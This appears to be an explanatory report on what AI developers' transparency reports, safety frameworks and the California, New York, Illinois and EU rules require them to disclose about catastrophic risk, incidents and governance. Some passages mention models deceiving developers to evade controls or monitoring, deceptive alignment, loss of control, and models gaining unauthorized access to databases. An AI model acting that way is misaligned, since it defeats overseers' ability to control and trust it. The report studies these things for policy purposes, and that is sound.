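# What AI developers' transparency reports disclose about catastrophic risk, safety staffing and governance

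## What transparency reports are and what accountability means

A transparency report is a document in which an AI developer tells the public how dangerous its model might be or what the company does to keep it safe. Most of these reports concern frontier models, the most capable of their time, and severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping its developer's control. Companies first published them voluntarily, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of them by law. Developers run most of the tests on their models and often use a model internally before anyone outside has seen it, so much of what outsiders know about these risks comes from what the developer chooses or is required to disclose.

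### The documents

A reader will meet six kinds of document. The developer writes all of them, but they differ in timing and in readership.

| Document | When the developer produces it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| System card (some companies say "model card") | With the release of a model | Anyone |
| Safety framework | At any time; it stands until the company revises it | Anyone |
| SB 53 transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone |
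| Model Report under the EU Code of Practice | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| Periodic risk report | Every three to six months, at Anthropic | Anyone, except for redacted passages |
| Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire | On joining the scheme | Anyone |

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on one model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results would count as alarming, and what it will do if it gets them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve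 of these frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of frontier AI models to publish a transparency report, which covers less than its name suggests. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the law's term for the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. A developer may put all of this in its system card, so there may be no separate report.

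The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a developer's Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and must state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, described these reports as basically system cards that companies hand to the AI Office, which understates what they must contain. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

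Periodic risk reports are the newest kind of transparency report. In its first Risk Report, published in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that its system cards mainly assess whether a model has dangerous abilities, and that the new series would go further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets specific rules for redaction and outside review of these reports. Finally, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, and publishes the companies' answers.

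### From a test to a safeguard

System cards and safety frameworks share a basic logic, which is easiest to see in biology. To learn whether a new model could help an amateur produce a known pathogen, a developer can recruit people with some basic scientific training, give half of them the model and the other half only ordinary reference tools, and ask experts to grade the plans each group writes. This is a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can help cause severe harm. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials with novices when it tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

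The result means little until the developer compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes at length, has a threshold called "High". A model reaches it in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model at this level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. To do so, it might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict access to vetted users. A higher threshold, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must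 have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The middle of this sequence requires judgement, because a company must decide whether its test results meet the threshold. The threshold doesn't specify how large an improvement counts as "meaningful", so if the group with the model scores ten points higher, two companies could disagree about whether the model has crossed it. A trial can also be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Acting without proof of danger is to the companies' credit, but it also means that a system card containing only test scores leaves out the reasoning that decided the release.

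### Where the documents came from

The system card descends from the model card, a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers attach one to each machine learning model they release. They were worried about bias and about models being used in settings they did not suit, rather than about dangers such as weapons. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal had nine sections, including the model's intended use, the factors that affect its performance (such as demographic group or type of camera) and results broken down by those factors. The two worked examples were a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

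Safety frameworks began separately. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and that September Anthropic became the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later.

By then, researchers were asking what this reporting was for. Two proposals from 2024 gave different answers, mostly because each assumed different readers for the reports.

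*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) was written for the public and took social media companies' transparency reports as its precedent. Google published the first of these in 2010, with counts of government requests to remove content or hand over information. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then declined steeply. The platforms had mostly become more transparent after scandals, and Bommasani and colleagues wanted AI developers to make reporting a habit while their industry was young. In 2023, an index by the same group had given ten leading developers an average of 37 points out of 100 for transparency. A year later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* noted some positive developments but found that transparency still ought to improve.

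Bommasani and colleagues based their design for transparency reports on six principles. Three come from what the better platforms did well: keep the information in one place, structure it clearly, and add the context a lay reader needs. The other three address the platforms' failures. Platforms chose what to report, so someone else should specify the contents. Their reports did not match one another, so the format should be standard. They often left out how they had calculated a figure, so reports should include the method. The design therefore has a fixed list of 100 indicators for every developer.

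One of their examples of a fixed list comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to report their content moderation staff by language. X, formerly Twitter, reported more than 2,000 moderators with English as their primary language, and at most two each for Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several others. X seems unlikely to have published that comparison voluntarily.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, set three goals for reporting: making people aware of the risks, pushing developers towards safer practice, and giving regulators enough information to act. They cared at least as much about who receives the information. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and deploys its models. Findings about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to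 independent experts and to other developers that report too. Reports could include occasions when a company's own safety procedures failed or went unused, but the proposal does not list the general public as a recipient. Developers can disclose more when fewer people receive the information, and the EU's Model Report relies on much the same trade-off.

### What it means to hold a developer to account

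A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a light-touch bill that treats "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Whether disclosure can ensure accountability depends on what accountability means, and people use the word loosely, often to mean good behaviour.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens offered a stricter definition, with EU institutions in mind. He counted an actor as accountable to a forum only if it has to explain and defend its conduct there, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and it may suffer consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish.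 Bovens argued that without the possibility of consequences, there is only "non-committal provision of information".

On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing something does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. A voluntary system card, for example, is addressed to everyone in general. Journalists and researchers can criticise it, and the developer may care about their criticism, but it does not have to answer them. The AI Office is much closer to a forum in Bovens's sense because it can ask for more samples of a model's outputs. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has also had the power since August 2026 to demand information or order a recall. The public has to judge from a less detailed document than the one these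 regulators receive in private.

Accountability in this sense also concerns the past, because an actor answers for what it has done. A safety framework consists largely of promises about the future, so on its own it gives a forum no conduct to judge. It becomes useful for accountability once a system card or risk report shows what the company did, because readers can then compare that with what it promised.

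*Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, raises a deeper objection. It disputes two usually unstated assumptions, that people who can see inside a system will understand it and that people who understand it can govern it. Either can be wrong. Engineers with complete access to a machine learning system sometimes cannot explain why it made a mistake. A company can bury the important fact under many trivial ones, intentionally or not. A disclosure describes a system at one moment, and the system changes afterwards. Exposure also does little to an organisation powerful enough to withstand it. Ananny and Crawford would rather have observers look across the whole system of people, code and institutions than inside one component.

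The objection applies most strongly to reports that consist mainly of test scores. A reader can know every score without knowing how the model will behave in use or who decided that the scores were good enough. The objection applies less to documents that set out commitments and decisions, because these concern the organisation around the model, which is roughly where Ananny and Crawford want people to look. Such documents still need readers with the skill and time to assess them. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

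### Four questions for a reader

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any statement in a transparency report: is it specific, can it be compared, can it be checked, and are there consequences if it is false?

Specificity comes first because a forum cannot judge a claim that no event could contradict. "We take biological risk seriously" is compatible with almost any conduct, whereas "We do not deploy a model above this threshold without these safeguards" rules out a particular action. Adding a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" makes such a commitment less specific.

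X's staffing figures were informative because readers could compare them. Two moderators for Dutch looks low beside the figure for English, though it might sound adequate alone. For an AI developer, the useful comparison may be with a rival or with its own figures from a year earlier, but neither works if the definitions differ.

Transparency reports are hard for outsiders to check. Bommasani and colleagues noted that social media companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm what their reports contained, and the same concern applies to AI developers. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but added that they still rely largely on self-reporting. If only the developer can verify a figure, readers have to take it on trust, however precise it is.

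The last question is whether the developer can face consequences, which Bovens requires for accountability. For a voluntary document, the consequences are mostly reputational. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and adds civil penalties for violations.

A single document can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. In its second Risk Report, of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The disclosure is specific, and anyone can compare the new verdict with the old one, but it is harder to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz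 (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed by how much the company had voluntarily revealed, but his favourable view depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a safety verdict that later turns out wrong does not necessarily breach the rule.

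## What the laws require developers to disclose

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law and a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that copy much of SB 53's wording and take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a developer that follows the Code of Practice must tell a regulator much more than any of the three states requires, though it may publish very little of that information.

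### What every frontier developer publishes in California

SB 53 places light duties on all frontier developers and heavier ones on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a rich company counts as large.

The enacted text of SB 53 in the AGORA archive requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

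None of these items concerns danger. Suppose a company with $300 million in revenue trains a frontier model and finds that it helps novices make a pathogen. The company could meet this duty with a half-page disclosure that omits the finding. The ban on false or misleading statements would apply to anything the company said about catastrophic risk, but no clause requires it to mention such risk.

The timing of a report depends on when the developer "deploys" the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. Developers must also report on "substantially modified" versions of existing models, but the law doesn't define that phrase. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they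 decide which modifications qualify, and a company that counts only major changes can update a model many times without publishing a new report.

### What large developers must add

A large frontier developer's report must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its own framework, their results, the extent to which external evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. The legal definition of catastrophic risk is limited to, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so reports need not cover smaller harms.

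The law doesn't say how long or detailed a summary must be, and it doesn't require a developer to publish its test scores, methods or examples of what the model produced. It doesn't require external evaluators either. A developer must only disclose how far they were involved, so it can comply by reporting that it used none.

The safety framework is the more demanding document. Large developers must describe how they approach ten subjects. Six concern the handling of a model:

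- setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards in light of the results
- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft
- managing risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

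The remaining four concern the company: how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, how it updates the framework, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and what internal governance it uses to make sure all of this happens.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, though the law does not set the thresholds or safeguards. Its most important effect on accountability is to make a formerly voluntary promise a legal obligation. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague pledge is much harder to breach than a specific one.

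Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, write that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. They defend the law's basic design, in which the state trusts companies to devise their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. The state relies on companies this way because they hold most of the technical expertise. Ziosi and colleagues also see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, because AI changes too fast for legislators to be confident about detailed rules now.

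Frameworks change often. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, even to weaken a commitment, and it can operate under the new policy for up to 30 days before publishing it. The law does not define "material". It also does not require the developer to mark what changed, so a reader needs a copy of the old version to check the justification.

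### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. This clause does not itself require a developer to carry out an assessment. But the developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and the developer must follow that framework.

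The Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot get them through a records request. For a model that a company uses only internally, the summary may be the only account of its risks that the company shares with outsiders.

Critical safety incidents also go to the Office, and here the duty falls on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The developer has 15 days from discovering any of the following:

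- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

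Under this definition, only the incident involving deception can occur without anyone being harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft. Ziosi and colleagues record that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such intrusions fall outside the definition unless they injure someone, do catastrophic damage or involve the model deceiving its developer in the way described above. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

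If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than the Office. The ordinary 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may have a later deadline.

The Office's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it will do to prevent a repeat. Members of the public can also submit reports. The Office may share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymized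 and aggregated information, which may show how many incidents there were but won't identify the companies involved.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and give a reason, as far as these concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. No official approves redactions in advance, and the law sets up no routine procedure for inspecting the hidden text, so readers have to trust the company that the redactions were necessary.

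Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement and comply with their frameworks. A large developer can therefore break the law by writing "we followed our framework for this release" in a system card if that is untrue, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

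Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect these fines. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts and report incidents, but this part of the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

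A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a government lawsuit over false safety statements might hurt a company's reputation more than the fine hurts its finances. But the fines alone are unlikely to change a decision about releasing a major model.

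SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal government contract or where federal law overrides it. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore excuse a developer from a disclosure that SB 53 would otherwise require.

### New York: faster reports and room for new rules

In early 2026, New York's legislators replaced the text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which they had passed in 2025, with one much closer to California's SB 53. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same revenue and computing thresholds and the same 30-day rule for modifications, and it requires the same basic facts and four summaries for each model and the same ten framework subjects. Its redaction rules and ban on false statements are almost identical. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared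 the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

New York's codified text, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording gives its Attorney General a better argument against a vague framework, although no court has yet had to decide what "in detail" requires.

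New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to gain time by postponing a conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Developers send these reports and their summaries of risk from internal use to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants to send the summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, which California does not require.

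Large developers must also file an ownership statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including people who held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. Operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day.

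New York's office can adopt regulations to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example about what happened after a critical safety incident. It has not yet used this power, but in principle it could ask for information that no state law now covers, including staffing figures, without new legislation. This may be the biggest difference from California's law, which gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power over what developers publish.

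Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, unlike the other two states' laws. It also does not require an independent check on developers, though a separate New York State Senate bill proposes third-party verification that they comply with their frameworks.

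### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe as its main addition in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine also considers this the most significant difference between the three laws.

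The audit begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist that it read them on the premises and take no notes away.

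The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named and empowered senior people to run them. The report must also include the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

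This partly closes the gap that redaction leaves in California, because someone outside the company will have compared the public version with the full one. However, the audit covers only compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Developers still write the frameworks themselves, so a company with weak commitments could pass by keeping them.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make models easier to compare. It requires an ownership statement similar to New York's, but developers must renew it every year. Developers must report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred. As in New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to commission an audit is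 a violation.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois law generally takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and some other duties, including the duty to have and publish a safety framework, start a year later. The delay to the framework duty matters little for the largest companies, since California already requires a framework from any company that meets its definition of a large frontier developer.

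### The European Union: more detail for fewer readers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the European market. A company that does not follow the Code of Practice may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* states that a small number of companies provide such models.

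That small number may grow. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement attached to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had written the text for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

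A company that signs the chapter must write a more specific safety framework than the American laws require. For each systemic risk on the Code's list (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the company must define measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. That forecast could help a government prepare, and none of the three state laws requires one.

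The company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Every update needs a changelog that describes what changed and why. At least once a year while it has a model on the market, the company must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons. This assessment produces the kind of evidence about past conduct that Bovens's definition of accountability calls for, but the Code does not require the company to publish it.

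For each model, the company then writes a Model Report. Besides the sample outputs and the conditions that would undermine the case for release, the report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, with the safety margins the company allowed for error
- an account of how the company decided to proceed and whether anyone outside influenced the decision
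- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the methods, scoring and any comparisons with human performance
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by external evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

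In California, by contrast, a developer can satisfy the law with summaries of its assessments and their results. These summaries may give readers only the developer's conclusion, without the evidence that a regulator could use to assess it in the European report.

Companies must send the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their case for the model's safety. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

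Incident reporting is also broader than in the United States. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. Stealing a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt, so companies must report thefts here that they would not have to report in California. The company must also provide a root cause analysis, and its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

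The public receives much less. Companies must publish summaries of the framework and Model Reports only where necessary, and may remove sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must at least describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level. No such summary is required if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first.

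The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can demand information and order recalls. It can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. These penalties enforce the AI Act. Departing from the voluntary Code is not in itself an offence, but a company that does so still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements some other way.

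### Disclosure by regime

None of the four regimes requires a developer to disclose how many people work on safety. The Code comes closest. It calls for companies to allocate appropriate human and other resources to managing systemic risk, and the Model Report must describe the access and resources that internal evaluation teams received. Illinois auditors will assess whether senior staff have the authority to ensure compliance, but the law does not require them to count staff.

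The table shows what each state law requires of large frontier developers and what the EU Code requires of its signatories. The entry on training data comes from the AI Act itself. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of the content used to train them.

| Item | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Illinois (SB 315, from 2027) | EU (Code of Practice) |
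|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses of the model | Public | Public | Public | Regulator only |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 | Regulator only; public summary if necessary |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Public, for material changes | Public, for material changes | Public, for material changes | Regulator only, for every update |
| Summary of risk assessments and results | Public | Public | Public | Public if necessary |
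| Detailed test results and sample outputs | Not required | Not required | Not required | Regulator only |
| Involvement of external evaluators | Public | Public | Public | Regulator only |
| Forecast of when models will reach the next level of danger | Not required | Not required | Not required | Regulator only |
| Risk from internal deployment | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only, within the Model Report |
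| Serious incidents | Regulator only, 15 days | Regulator only, 72 hours | Regulator only, 72 hours | Regulator only, 2 to 15 days |
| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Public with redactions, from 2028 | Not required |
| Major owners | Not required | Filed with regulator | Filed with regulator | Not required |
| Summary of training data | Not required | Not required | Not required | Public, under the AI Act |
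| Number of safety staff | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

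## What voluntary schemes ask for and what they have produced

Before any of these laws took effect, governments asked AI companies for several sets of voluntary promises. In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2024, companies at the Seoul summit agreed to publish safety frameworks. Of these, only the G7 code later gained a standard form for companies to report their practices.

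### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. The resulting code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. The OECD built a questionnaire around these actions and launched it in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), counts 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

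Nearly all the questions in version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* call for free text. Two come close to asking about severe risk. Question 1a asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and question 1h asks how it works with others to reduce risks, "in particular systemic risks". The framework defines neither term, and no question requires a test result, a capability threshold or the number of people who work on safety.

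Organisations confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full, without reviewing or verifying them.

Twenty-five organisations submitted reports in 2025. When 24 of them had done so, Bogen and colleagues counted nine from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. Most were large companies, but three had fewer than ten employees, and one was a South Korean preparatory school. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, while Meta and xAI did not. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users, which makes their answers hard to compare.

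Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 submissions for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025). According to the OECD's summary of that analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations combined numerical measures with expert judgement to identify risks, and many used red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks. But an earlier OECD summary, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, gives societal bias as an example of a systemic risk, so some of these firms may not have been examining weapons or loss of control.

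On governance, the analysis found dedicated teams, specialised committees and board-level oversight. Companies that sell to consumers often publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information through contracts. Contact with governments and academics was common but less developed with civil society.

All of this is self-reported by the companies. A reader learns that a company has a risk committee but not whether the committee has ever delayed a release. Several participants did tell the OECD that filling in the form had clarified internal roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

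### Four answers to one question

Developers could use the open-ended Question 1a to describe the worst dangers of their models. Four of the largest developers answered it in April 2025, and their answers differed greatly.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three capabilities the company tracks: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks; and the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may release a model with appropriate safeguards if it poses low or medium risk in these areas, but a model with high or critical risk needs further review and mitigation first. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment.

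OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the "High" and "Critical" levels of the company's Preparedness Framework, then lists eight broader areas of risk without ranking them. The list includes help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks alongside bias, privacy and unclear responsibilities among business partners.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google wrote that it had a taxonomy of risks covering safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It also described its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. One set concerns misuse and another concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Google did not specify in this answer which kinds of misuse it meant, but two questions later it listed offensive cybersecurity, self-proliferation, persuasion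 and harms to children among the risks it tests for.

Anthropic answered with a single sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It answered most of the other questions in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) the same way, which explains why its submission has only 10 pages in the table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, compared with 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. A company can reasonably avoid writing everything twice, but Anthropic can rewrite its website at any time, so the submission is a poor record of its position in April 2025. Anyone who wants to compare that position with a later one needs an archived copy of the site.

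In their answers, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google explained how they classify risks, but none of the four companies said how dangerous any of its models was. Microsoft's promise to pause is the most useful for accountability because it commits the company to a specific action, although Microsoft itself decides whether it has mitigated a risk "sufficiently".

### Version 2.0 and its critics

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how large companies disclose AI risks, describes it as an improvement. Structured questions replace the open-ended ones, with separate sets for model developers, application providers and deployers. The form now has explicit questions about AI agents and systemic risks, and gives indicative thresholds for systemic risks. In one question, organisations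 may describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risk.

Saeri and colleagues object that the form still does not ask organisations which risks they are exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any risk it faces.

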